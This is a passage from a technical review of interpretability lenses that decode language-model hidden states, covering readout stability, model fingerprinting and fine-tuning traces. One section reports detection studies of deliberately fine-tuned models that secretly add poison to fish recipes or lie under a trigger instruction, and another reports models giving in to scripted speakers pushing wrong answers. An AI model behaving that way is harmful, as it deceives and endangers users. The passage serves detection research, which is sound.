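Yu and colleagues illustrate this with three cases. The first two reword the same question, whose correct answer is "Greek". The model answered "film" to one rewording and "English" to the other. In the third case, the model's answer changed from "Spanish" to "unknown". In all three, the margins for the original and reworded questions were similar in the early and middle layers and diverged in the late layers.

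The researchers selected cases in which the answer had changed, so the margins had to differ by the last layer. The readouts also show that the gap appeared in the late layers. Three cases are too few to show how typical this is, and similar margins in early layers could also mean that the lens fails to decode the answer there for either version. Yu and colleagues present the readouts as a diagnostic and don't claim that the late layers cause the errors.

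This late separation is consistent with the earlier differences in the maths problems. The top token at a middle layer does not have to be an answer, so it can change while the margin between two possible answers stays the same.

Neither result determines how much the top-k sets overlap. If two readouts have the same top token, their top-20 sets share at least that token, so their Jaccard overlap can be anywhere from 0.03 to 1. If the top tokens differ, the overlap can be anywhere from 0 to 1. It would be 1 if the two tokens had only swapped places. A margin between two answers doesn't determine the overlap either, since both tokens could be far below the cutoff. Han and colleagues ran the lens on all 677 pairs, so a direct test would require little more than saving 20 tokens per layer instead of one. Shuffling the pairs would provide the unrelated prompts.

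### Adding other speakers to the prompt

A larger change is to add text that contradicts the model. Ni and Zou used incomplete statements with an unstated intermediate step, such as "The capital city of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is". The model first completes the statement alone. Three scripted speakers then all give the same wrong answer, such as "Rome", and the model completes the statement again. The intermediate concept, here Spain, never appears in the conversation.

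They decoded the hidden state at the last token before the second answer. Their main decoder was the Jacobian lens, a fitted lens that first multiplies the state by that layer's average first-order effect on the final state. The score in the table is the original concept's hit rate minus control at k = 100, averaged over layers they chose in advance. It covers only cases where the model gave in and repeated the wrong answer.

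| Model | Gave in | Score after giving in | Compared with speakers who agreed | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Score, earlier answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 52% | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 28% | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 6% | 71% | 0.25 |

The fourth column is the best measure of persistence because it compares the same questions under two conversations. When the speakers argued for a wrong answer and the model gave in, Qwen3.5-4B kept 89 percent of the score it had when the speakers agreed with it, while Llama kept 6 percent. The logit lens scored at most 0.06 on the same states in every model, so a researcher using only that lens would have concluded that the concept had almost disappeared from the top 100.

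These results come almost entirely from questions about birthplaces and universities. Three of the four models never gave in on capital cities, and Qwen3.6-27B gave in only 14 times.

The score can fall even when the model doesn't give in. In one control, the speakers agreed with the model, but one mentioned that "some say" the intermediate concept is a different one. This lowered the score from 0.50 to 0.19 in Qwen3.6-27B and from 0.52 to 0.20 in Llama, although neither model changed its answer. In those two models, much of the loss may come from another name appearing in the prompt.

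Changing the model's own earlier answer can also affect how readable the concept is. Ni and Zou replaced that answer with "(answer submitted)" and left the rest of the conversation unchanged. On questions where the model gave in both times, this raised Llama's score by 0.23 and lowered Qwen3.5-4B's by 0.44.

A low score also doesn't mean the model has lost the concept. In a separate check, a coordinator told the models which concept to state, whatever they believed. Scores for the original concept fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to between 0 and 0.04 in the other three, compared with 0.48 to 0.79 when the models answered alone. The question was still in the prompt, but the models may not have needed to work out the answer. Tokens can also leave the top 100 without falling far. In Llama, the original concept ranked about 3.5 times better than the control on average after the model gave in,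 despite a score of only 0.03.

The readouts also gained tokens. After adopting the speakers' wrong answer, the three models other than Llama scored 0.16 to 0.40 for the concept behind it, compared with 0 to 0.03 when one speaker had only mentioned that answer. The models seem to have inferred the concept from the wrong answer, but Ni and Zou don't claim this. Except for the capital cities, each wrong answer fits many concepts, so the readout may reflect a loose association.

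They also tested whether the models could still use the original concept. They added the concept's Jacobian-lens direction to the hidden state of models that had given in, one layer at a time. At the best strength, the original answer became the most likely next token in 41 percent of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19 percent for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8 and 9 percent for a control concept. For Gemma, this happened in at most 4 percent of cases, although the concept was about as readable in Gemma as in Qwen3.6-27B. A token that persists in a readout can evidently have more influence in one model than in another.

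These scores measure only one concept per question, so they would be the same even if all the other tokens in the top 100 had changed.

### Tokens that persist on unrelated text

A token can also recur because of a model's training, whatever the prompt is about. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tests this on 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, on a single narrow subject. The study runs 10,000 unrelated texts through each model before and after the fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions, it calculates the average difference between the two models' middle-layer states:

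d_j = average over texts of (h_after − h_before) at position j

Whatever varies from text to text tends to cancel out, while a shift that occurs on every text remains.

The study decodes d_j with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which gave better results. Patchscope inserts a scaled copy of the vector into a prompt that repeats words in pairs, then records the token the model predicts next. If the vector resembles a word, the model tends to repeat that word. Another language model judged whether each of the top 20 tokens was relevant to the subject of the fine-tuning. At the best of the five positions, 20 to 80 percent of the Patchscope tokens were relevant, depending on the model and the kind of fine-tuning. One model had developed a preference for cats after training only on number sequences, and its top ten tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

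With these tokens and five prompts to put to the models before and after fine-tuning, the automated investigator identified the broad subject for 91 percent of the models. An investigator without the decoded results identified it for 39 percent, even with 50 prompts. The tokens don't explain the whole difference, because the more successful investigator also saw text that the models had written with d_j added to their states.

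The researchers attribute the shift to overfitting. Every document in a narrow training set shares the same subject, so a model can lower its training loss by representing that subject all the time. To test this, the researchers replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's state along d_j with the same component from the original model. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested. Predictions on ordinary text improved in the Qwen and Llama models, as overfitting would predict. In Gemma they got slightly worse, but by about as much as when the researchers replaced components along unrelated directions.

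The results of mixing ordinary text into the training data also support this explanation. Adding 4,000 ordinary documents to 40,000 fine-tuning documents was enough to weaken the traces substantially. In Llama the traces disappeared, although the model also learned less of what the fine-tuning documents taught. With equal amounts of both, the investigator no longer did well on any of the models. The broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no detectable trace, so these persistent tokens seem to come mainly from narrow training data.

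The tokens come from an average, so they don't show that any individual text had a stable top-k set. The shift could be far too small to bring "cat" into the top 20 on an ordinary web page and still decode clearly once the researchers isolate it. If the shift is large enough to affect individual readouts, a mismatched-prompt control would subtract its tokens as background, removing them from an analysis of the prompt even though they reflect something real about the model's training.

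### When neutral prompts show no trace

Such traces don't always appear. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) looked for them in three fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B. They trained the German-cities model to answer "Name a place related to the number N" with former German cities, and it also began to mention German nationalism and the Nazi era. The Malicious-fish model added poisonous ingredients to fish recipes but not other recipes. The Obvious-lies model gave false answers, mostly when the prompt contained a particular instruction.

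They ran the original and fine-tuned models on generic instructions and averaged the difference between their hidden states at the last token before the reply, which they call the neutral trace. They decoded each trace with the logit lens at layer 32 of 40 and searched the top 100 tokens for words related to each behaviour. They also added each trace to its own model's hidden states and used 12 prompts to ask the model about its behaviour.

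| Model | Related tokens in the top 100 | Examples from the top of the list | Change in the share of prompts where the model described its behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| German-cities | 12 | Germany, Deutschland, GmbH | +0.25 |
| Malicious-fish | 0 | Here, Sure | −0.58 |
| Obvious-lies | 0 | Certainly, good, Interesting | −0.08 |

The neutral trace revealed the trained behaviour only in German-cities. The lens doesn't seem to have caused the failure on Malicious-fish, because when Kutsyk and Zieliński computed the same difference on prompts from that model's training data, ten tokens related to poison or fish appeared in the top 100.

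The count of 12 for German-cities is slightly inflated. The researchers added German, Chinese and Japanese words to their search lists because those languages were common in the decoded tokens. Some of the German words, such as "Hallo" and "Entwicklung" (development), reflect the language and have no connection with nationalism. But "Germany" and "Deutschland" would stand out on generic prompts with any reasonable search list, and adding the trace made the model describe the behaviour on three more of the 12 prompts.

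Kutsyk and Zieliński attribute the difference to whether training confined the behaviour to certain prompts. About 70 percent of the Malicious-fish examples were safe recipes, which taught the model when to leave the poison out. Obvious-lies gave harmful or false answers on 25 percent of test prompts that contained the special instruction and 0.7 percent of those that didn't. German-cities had neither ordinary examples nor a special instruction to set the behaviour apart, so the behaviour could spread to any prompt.

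This explains why no poison tokens appeared, but it's less clear why cooking tokens were missing too. All the Malicious-fish examples were recipes, so overfitting should produce a general shift toward food. The search list included "recipe" and "ingredient", and neither appeared. The difference may come from the method. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* decodes the first few tokens of a text at a middle layer, mostly with Patchscope. Kutsyk and Zieliński decoded a late layer just before a reply, where the next token is often something like "Here" or "Sure". Such words could push the subject out of the list even if some trace of it remained. Running both methods on the same model would test this explanation.

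### Vectors that capture an instruction

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) averaged over prompts to isolate the effect of an instruction rather than the effect of training. They used six instructions about the form of a reply, such as avoiding commas or using quotation marks. For each, they ran the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 406 to 483 examples with and without the instruction, and averaged the difference between the hidden states. The resulting task vector should capture what the instruction contributes, whatever the rest of the prompt is about.

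Adding these vectors to the base model, which lacked the instruction training, made it follow the instructions more often. The effect was strongest in the middle to late layers, and Sun and colleagues chose layer 17 of 28 as their default. The table gives some of the top ten tokens they decoded from the vectors at three layers.

| Instruction | Layer 3 | Layer 15 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use quotation marks | nope, arrange, positioned | enclosing, surrounding, bracket | quote, quotes, quotation |
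| Write multiple sections | importantly, overall, heavy | ensuing, trap | section, ## |
| Include a title | positioning, princip | installations, tops | either, also, hockey |

The quotation vector decodes to understandable tokens by layer 15. The sections vector does so by layer 20, where its tokens include ##, a common heading marker. The title vector's tokens are still diffuse at layer 20. Sun and colleagues conclude that decoding gives only limited insight into these vectors. It produces recognizable cues for instructions about explicit structure, but abstract lists of tokens for the others. As with Nadaf's function vectors, a vector can have a reliable effect on many prompts without decoding to tokens that describe it.

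Recurrence can also be misleading in the early layers. At layer 3, "adam" is in the top ten for four of the six instructions and "importantly" for three. The lists for writing multiple sections and for writing in capital letters share at least three of their ten tokens, far more than random sets would. By layer 20, the quotation and sections vectors decode to sensible words, and their lists share no tokens.

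The shared tokens may appear because the prompt contains an extra instruction, whatever it says, or because the decoder generally favors them. In either case, a researcher couldn't use them to identify the instruction. The token that recurs most often at layer 3 is "adam", which has no apparent connection to any of the six instructions.

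## How specific are the token sets to one model?

A token that persists across prompts may also appear on other models' lists, and then it reveals little about the model that produced it. Researchers can measure how specific the token sets are to one model by giving several models the same prompts and comparing their top-k sets. Low overlap is harder to interpret than high overlap, because the lens may work in one model and fail in another.

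### The same prompts in 32 models

Wu and colleagues made this comparison for TokenPrint, their method for recognizing related models. They wrote 250 prompts in 13 subject areas, including "The capital of Burkina Faso is", the first lines of a Python function and statements in Chinese about Chinese history. They fixed the list before comparing any models. They ran the prompts through 32 open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and applied the logit lens to the hidden state at the last token. To compare models with different numbers of layers, they decoded each one at a quarter, half and three-quarters of its depth, and two layers from the end.

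Token IDs differ between tokenizers, so they compared the decoded text of the top 20 tokens, with surrounding spaces removed. They first removed tokens whose rows in W_U were more than five times, or less than a fifth, the length of the median row. This filter removed at most 1.6 percent of any vocabulary. It made no real difference because those tokens almost never reached the top 100, so extreme row lengths don't explain the overlaps.

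For models A and B, and different prompts i and j, the measure is

corrected overlap = average J(A on i, B on i) − average J(A on i, B on j)

The second average is the mismatched-prompt control, which uses 200 random pairs of different prompts for each pair of models. The table gives the results two layers from the end. The token counts are approximate because they come from averages.

| Relationship between the two models | Pairs | Raw overlap | Shared tokens out of 20 | Corrected overlap |
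|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same training data, separate weights | 3 | 0.48 | 13 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 3 | 0.39 | 11 | 0.33 |
| Same family, different size | 36 | 0.38 | 11 | 0.28 |
| Same developer, next generation | 30 | 0.37 | 11 | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.22 | 7 | 0.17 |

Two models with no documented relationship share about seven of their top 20 tokens when given the same prompt and about two when given different prompts. The prompt therefore accounts for roughly five of the shared tokens, and one model's list is far from unique to that model.

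The relationship between two models is also hard to identify from their overlap alone, because different relationships can produce similar values. GPT2-XL and Meta's OPT-6.7B have separate weights but were trained on overlapping web text. Their raw overlap is 0.40, about the same as for a fine-tuned model and its base.

### What the control measures

The control varies a lot between models. It averages 0.027 (about one shared token) for pairs of Llama models and 0.128 (between four and five) for pairs of Qwen2.5 models. Correcting for the control changes some comparisons. Pairs of Gemma-2 models have a much higher raw overlap than pairs of Llama models (0.38 against 0.28), but their corrected overlaps are almost the same (0.27 and 0.25).

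The control also depends on depth and tokenizer. At three-quarters depth, it is 0.068 (about two and a half tokens) for pairs with the same tokenizer and 0.012 (about half a token) for other pairs. Both values are lower than those near the last layer.

The control compares one model's list with another model's, so its low value of 0.012 doesn't show that either model's readouts change from prompt to prompt. Suppose model A's top three tokens are always "the", "a" and "an", and model B's are always "of", "in" and "to". The control would be zero even though neither list ever changes.

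A positive corrected overlap is more informative because it shows that both models' lists vary with the prompt. If model A's list never changed, its average overlap with B's lists would be the same whether or not the prompts matched, and the corrected overlap would be zero. The positive values in the table don't show whether a list would stay the same if the prompt were paraphrased.

Wu and colleagues have released the lists, so anyone could calculate the missing control by comparing each model's lists with one another. The prompts include no English paraphrases, but a few facts appear in two languages, such as the capital of Germany in English and French. These pairs would allow a small test of invariance, although a change of language is much larger than a change of wording.

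### Family resemblance and its limits

Wu and colleagues tested how well the lists separate families by calculating how often two random lists from the same family overlap more than two random lists from different families, which would happen 50 percent of the time by chance.

| Where the tokens come from | Same-family pair overlaps more |
|---|---|
| A quarter of the way through | 72% |
| Halfway | 70% |
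| Three-quarters of the way through | 77% |
| Two layers from the end | 86% |
| Final output | 90% |

The final output separates families best, and anyone who can see a model's top tokens can use it without a lens. Even its top five tokens give 87 percent. The results for middle layers may be weaker because layers at the same fraction of the depth are at different stages of the computation, or because the lens decodes some of them badly. The weaker results therefore don't show that related models compute less similar things in those layers.

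The method is less reliable at identifying a particular relative. The researchers tested it on five models that DeepSeek made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on the output of its reasoning model R1. For each, they ranked 33 candidates by raw overlap.

| Model made with R1's output | Most similar candidate | True base |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (0.58) | Qwen2.5-32B (0.57) |
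| R1-Qwen-14B | R1-Qwen-32B (0.47) | Qwen2.5-14B (0.46) |
| R1-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.31) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.31) |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B (0.27) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (0.26) |
| R1-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (0.32) | Llama-3.1-8B (0.29) |

The true base model ranked first in one of the five cases and second to a related model in the other four. When the researchers removed the true base from the candidates, the top match was always a model from the same developer. The top match is therefore good evidence of the base model's family but doesn't reliably identify the base model itself.

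How many tokens a model's list shares with its base model's list depends on the later training. R1-Llama-8B shares about nine tokens with its base, only two more than unrelated models share on average. Qwen2.5-32B and its instruction-tuned version share about 18 (J = 0.81), which fits the earlier finding that broad chat training has little detectable effect on unrelated text. Storing the instruction-tuned version in 4 bits changes its lists about as much as instruction tuning did, so a difference of two tokens between two models could come from compression alone.

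### Shared content, shared data or shared word statistics

Two models' sets could share a token because both models have learned the same fact, because they were trained on the same text, or because the token is common after prompts of that kind. TokenPrint provides the best evidence on training data.

The three pairs in the top row of the table are all from the Pythia family. They share a tokenizer and training recipe as well as training text, so Wu and colleagues looked for other models trained on that text, a public collection called the Pile. They compared final outputs, where pairs of Pythia models have a corrected overlap of 0.43. GPT-NeoX-20B, from a separate project at the same organization, also reached 0.43 with Pythia, as did RWKV, which isn't a transformer. Cerebras-GPT, which comes from another company and has a different tokenizer and recipe, reached 0.35. Unrelated models overlapped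 by 0.15. Pythia models of different sizes overlapped by 0.46 whether or not they were trained on the text in the same order.

This is strong evidence that training data shapes the lists, but models learn both facts and habits of wording from that data, and the agreement could come from either. After 0.7 percent of training, two Pythia models had a corrected overlap of 0.25, but the correct answer was among the top 20 tokens for just 2 percent of the 121 prompts with a clear answer. Shared factual knowledge therefore can't explain much of this early agreement, which more likely comes from the kinds of words that follow such phrases in the Pile. The overlap peaked at 0.43 after 5.6 percent of training and ended at 0.34.

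The control doesn't remove this kind of agreement. Most of its mismatched pairs combine very different texts, such as a sentence about chemistry and a line of code, so any token that suits English prose but not code counts as specific to the prompt. The 250 prompts include 16 of the form "The capital of France is". Using these as controls for each other would leave mainly agreement about particular capitals.

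How specific a token list is to a model family can also depend on the subject of the prompt. At three-quarters depth, Qwen models' lists overlapped with each other 6.2 times as much as with Llama models' lists on prompts in Chinese, but less than twice as much on code (0.14 against 0.08).

### Agreement built into a direction

Agreement between models can also come from the way researchers construct the vector they decode. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond to questions about things that don't exist, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" To detect such questions, they built a direction from each model's unembedding matrix by averaging the rows for "I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It" and "This", then subtracting the average of the rows for "The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo" and "1".

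Galeone and colleagues built the direction separately in small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and ranked each model's vocabulary by its alignment with the direction. In all three models, the top tokens included "Unfortunately", "There", "Sadly", "It", "I" and "Sorry", and the bottom ones included "Paris" and "Tokyo". Galeone and colleagues call this alignment universal. Four of these six top tokens and both cities are in the lists they used to build the direction, although they state that these are not the tokens they built it from.

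The tokens used to build the direction would rank high or low even if the rows were unrelated. If all the rows were perpendicular and had length 1, each of the five added tokens would have a cosine similarity of 0.32 with the direction, each subtracted token would have −0.32, and every other token would have 0. The lists would then be the same in every model because the researchers chose the same words each time.

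"Sadly" and "Sorry" are better evidence, since neither word was used in the calculation. In Gemma, the same is true of the Italian "purtroppo" and the French "malheureusement", which both mean "unfortunately". These results show that words of regret have similar rows in separately trained models. The calculation uses no prompts, though, so it provides no evidence about the models' hidden states. When Galeone and colleagues instead computed a direction from Gemma's hidden states on questions about real and invented names, it separated the two kinds of question perfectly but decoded to a mixture of unrelated tokens.

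Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWEET*, found agreement between models that their method hadn't built in. They added irrelevant facts to maths problems and compared the hidden states of five reasoning models with and without these facts. One comparison kept the written solution the same and used the positions where the added facts changed the next-token prediction most. For each model, they averaged the difference in hidden states over up to 20 problems and decoded the average about three-quarters of the way through the layers.

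| Model | Top tokens (Chinese ones translated) |
|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | also, given, mention, additionally |
| R1-Qwen-7B | additionally (three forms), unrelated |
| R1-Llama-8B | given (four forms) |
| R1-Qwen-32B | there is also, unrelated, other, there is a (all Chinese) |
| Qwen3-4B | one more (Chinese), given, mention (two Chinese words) |

All five lists concern adding or mentioning something, but Jaccard overlap misses most of this similarity. R1-Qwen-1.5B and R1-Qwen-32B share two of their top ten tokens (J = 0.11) because the larger model's list is mostly in Chinese. TokenPrint's overlaps may understate shared content for the same reason.

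The tokens may have a simple meaning, since "also" and "additionally" are natural words for introducing an extra fact. But the direction's effect is consistent with its tokens. When Fu and colleagues removed it from the output weights of selected neurons, the share of responses that repeated the irrelevant fact's wording fell from 64 to 14 percent. A second direction, based on averages over whole responses, decoded to fragments such as "ird" and "ieber" in all five models. The readable direction also became mostly unreadable a quarter of the way through the model, so its agreement across models holds only for some layers.

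### The lens works unevenly across models

If one model's list is nonsense and another's contains sensible words, the lens may be less accurate for the first model, even if the models' content is similar. In 2021, nostalgebraist found that the logit lens extracted little useful information from GPT-Neo, an open family of models similar in design to GPT-3, and tried including the model's last layer in the lens. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues showed that this helped only partly. In one example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, even the extended lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

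On BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens tended to return the input token, often with very high probability in BLOOM. Belrose and colleagues developed the tuned lens partly to fix such failures.

Decoded tokens that repeat the input can distort tests of stability. Prompts that end in the same word would share that token regardless of topic. Two models that both repeat their input would also agree on every prompt. A mismatched-prompt control would remove this agreement only when the two prompts ended in the same word.

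Newer models differ in how soon their readouts resemble the final prediction. Wu and colleagues compared each model's top 20 tokens at three-quarters depth with its final top 20. The overlap was 0.39 in the smallest Qwen3 model but only 0.01 in the 32-billion-parameter version, which is less than one shared token per prompt. Three sizes of Pythia all scored between 0.44 and 0.47, so size alone doesn't explain the drop. Wu and colleagues attribute it to differences in how developers train larger models. They interpret the low overlap as the prediction forming later, but it could also mean that the large Qwen3 model's middle layers use coordinates that the logit lens can't decode.

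### When a method built on the lens fails to transfer

A method called DoLa provides a practical test, because it works only if early readouts contain useful information. Its designers assumed that facts gain probability in the later layers, so that the increase from an early layer to the last would favour true answers. DoLa scores each reasonably likely token by

log p_final(t) − log p_early(t)

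where p_early comes from the logit lens. At each step, DoLa uses the early layer whose predictions differ most from the final ones.

The original tests of DoLa used only the first generation of Llama models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested it on ten models from seven families. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, DoLa raised the accuracy of the first Llama-7B from 26 to 32 percent and of Pythia-6.9B from 23 to 26 percent. It made no difference for Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B or OLMo-7B, and it lowered Qwen2-72B from 44 to 39 percent. Each result uses the best settings the researchers found for that model, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the differences between models.

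Part of the original gain also came from a scoring error. The original study summed scores without first converting them to probabilities, which favoured longer answers. Da Silva and colleagues reproduced most of the effect without contrasting any layers, by shifting all of Llama-7B's final logits upward. This raised one of its TruthfulQA scores from 0.41 to 0.62, close to the original study's 0.64. With correct scoring, DoLa reached 0.52.

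They then followed the answers through the layers with the logit lens. In most models, the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers both stayed near zero and began to rise at the same layer, so subtracting an earlier layer did little to separate them. In Gemma-2-9B, by contrast, the top token had a probability near 100 percent in the early layers. That token may not have been an early answer, since BLOOM's confident early tokens were copies of the input. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' architectures but found no feature that explained where DoLa worked.

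*PruneCD* (2025) found that the early predictions DoLa used in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average entropy of 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the full model. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The maximum for a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens is 11.76 in natural-log units, so if the study used those units, the early readout spread probability almost evenly across the vocabulary. Subtracting such a readout from the final scores, as DoLa does, would barely change the prediction, because every token's score would fall by nearly the same amount.

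Comparing early top-k sets from this Llama model and Gemma-2-9B would therefore mix a large difference in confidence with any difference in content.

More recent results for layer contrasts are no better. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested 24 versions on Mistral-7B and Qwen-8B, using 400 questions that the models had answered confidently, half of them wrongly and half correctly. Among versions that kept at least 97 percent of the correct answers, the best gained only two to four answers overall. One version that subtracted a late layer's scores in Qwen-8B kept 1 percent of the correct answers. The paper argues that the intermediate layers contain too little information about obscure facts, so subtracting their scores mostly adds noise. The same results could arise if the layers contain the information but the logit lens can't decode it.

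## Do the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens read intermediate layers better?

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both multiply a layer's hidden state by a matrix before decoding it, which is meant to correct for differences in coordinates between layers. Researchers train the tuned lens to predict the model's output, but build the Jacobian lens by measuring how a hidden state affects the output. The two lenses can give very different tokens for the same state.

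### Training a map to match the final prediction

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues gave each layer a matrix A_l and a constant vector b_l. The tuned lens decodes a state as

softmax(W_U norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

Training starts with a matrix that changes nothing, so the tuned lens begins as the logit lens. Each step adjusts A_l and b_l to reduce the divergence between the readout and the model's final prediction at the same position, while the model's weights stay fixed. Belrose and colleagues used 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

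The tuned lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens in every model family tested. Maps fitted to LLaMA-13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna-13B, a chat model made from it, as maps fitted to Vicuna itself. Removing the directions that most influenced the lens's readout also tended to change the model's own output a lot.

But a lens can predict the output well and still describe the state badly. Suppose a middle layer has computed "spider", and later layers will turn this into "eight". The training loss rewards the lens for giving "eight", even though the model hasn't computed it yet. If the state contains any sign that a number comes next, the lens can learn to produce likely numbers, and "spider" may never reach the top of the decoded token list.

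Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their employer, Anthropic. In one prompt, the model had to identify Mars to answer "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38 percent of the way through the model onward. The logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" before 58 percent, and "Mars" and "red" only later. The Jacobian lens, which the study introduced, gave "color", then "Mars", then "red".

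In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix was almost the identity, so nearly all of its advantage over the logit lens came from the constant b_l. This constant is the same for every prompt, which strengthens the earlier doubt about Gupta and colleagues' "guess-then-refine" pattern, although they studied different models.

### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens ranks tokens by how much a hidden state tends to make the model say them, either now or later in the text. Gurnee and colleagues build it once for each model:

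1. Run the model on a text and record its hidden states.
2. Choose a layer l and a position t. Calculate how fast each coordinate of the final state, at position t and at every later position, changes when each coordinate of the layer's state changes slightly. For each pair of positions, these rates form a matrix called the Jacobian.
3. Average the matrices over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, which gives one matrix per layer.

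In symbols,

J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t over all texts, all t and all t′ ≥ t

To decode a state, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's own normalization and unembedding matrix:

softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

If J_l were the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens would be the same as the logit lens. For Sonnet 4.5, the lens used the second-to-last layer's states instead of the final layer's, because including the last layer sometimes added noisy tokens.

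They average over texts because the Jacobian from a single text mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with how that text uses the word. The invented figures below show how much four tokens' scores rise when the "spider" part of a state gets stronger.

| The text asks about | spider | eight | flies | silk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Diet | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Webs | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
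| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In each text, another token gains more than "spider". Only "spider" gains in all of them, so it has the highest average. With a thousand unrelated texts, the other effects would average out to nearly zero.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) formally derives that the lens's average favours directions whose effects are large and consistent across texts and later positions. Such a direction can explain almost all of the variation in the hidden states or almost none of it, so we can't infer from a token's high rank how much of the state it describes. In Sonnet 4.5's middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues could typically distinguish about 25 active token directions at a time. Together these explained at most 10 percent of the variation in the states beyond what random directions explained.

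### Derivatives and predictions

In theory, the two lenses could be more alike than the Mars example suggests. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, compare the average derivative with the best straight-line prediction. The best prediction of an output y from an input x has the slope

Cov(y, x) / Var(x)

where Cov is the covariance and Var the variance. If x follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, this slope equals the average derivative of y. For example, if y = x³ and x is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, both are 3. If x instead clusters tightly around −1 and 1, the average derivative is still about 3, but the best prediction has a slope of about 1.

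The same result holds for vectors and matrices. If hidden states were Gaussian, the Jacobian lens would therefore be close to the best linear predictor of the final state averaged over the current and later positions. It could then, like the tuned lens, decode a prediction at a layer where the model has not yet computed it.

However, the proof treats the final states as a function of a single hidden state. In a transformer they also depend on the states at other positions, which often contain related information. Suppose a token's final score is

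y = 0.2x + 0.8z

where x comes from the state we are decoding, z comes from another position, and z is 0.9x on average. The best prediction from x alone has a slope of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92, because x is a good clue to z. The derivative with respect to x is only 0.2, because changing x leaves z where it was. A lens trained to predict would credit the first state with work that the model does elsewhere, and this is probably one reason why the tuned lens gives the answer so early. The tuned lens also adds a constant and aims only at the next token, so the two lenses would differ even if hidden states were Gaussian.

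### The layers that remain unreadable

The Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5. Its tokens make sense from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through, and in the last few layers they turn into the predicted next token. Even in the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues sometimes found top tokens they couldn't interpret.

They don't know whether the early layers contain nothing a word could name or contain something the lens can't decode. To look for a change in the model itself, they blended the input vectors of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the state moved gradually from one country to the other as the blend changed. From about 38 percent of the model's depth onward, the state stayed near one country as the blend changed, then jumped to the other. This measurement doesn't use a lens, so something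 in the model itself changes near the depth where the readouts become meaningful.

But the lens also gets worse in early layers for mathematical reasons. In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues estimated the error from replacing a curved function with a straight line and the error from hidden states not being Gaussian. Both errors grew with distance from the final layer. The lens could therefore produce noise at an early layer even if that layer contains a concept that a word can name.

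### Finding unspoken steps

To compare the lenses systematically, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a known concept that appears neither in the prompt nor as the next token. The sets included two-step factual questions, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. They counted a concept as found if it appeared among a lens's top k tokens at any layer, and combined the results for many values of k into one score.

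The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on factual questions and word associations but substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing on word associations and rhymes. For those two sets, the researchers decoded the state at a full stop or a line break, where the next token carries little information about the content.

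This score doesn't subtract the rate at which unrelated concepts appear, and checking every layer gives any lens many chances to score a hit. When Ni and Zou subtracted a control concept's hit rate, the Jacobian lens still scored far higher than the logit lens in three of their four models. This makes it much less likely that the advantage comes from a loose scoring rule.

*J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, has a similar example from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. For the prompt "the animal that spins webs has", the Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24. In the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26.

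The order reverses when the task is to match the model's own next-token prediction. The tuned lens was best at every layer of Sonnet 4.5, and the Jacobian lens was worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the model. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage because they want to see the steps that come before the output. A test of next-token prediction therefore doesn't measure whether the lens shows those steps.

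### Swapping one concept for another

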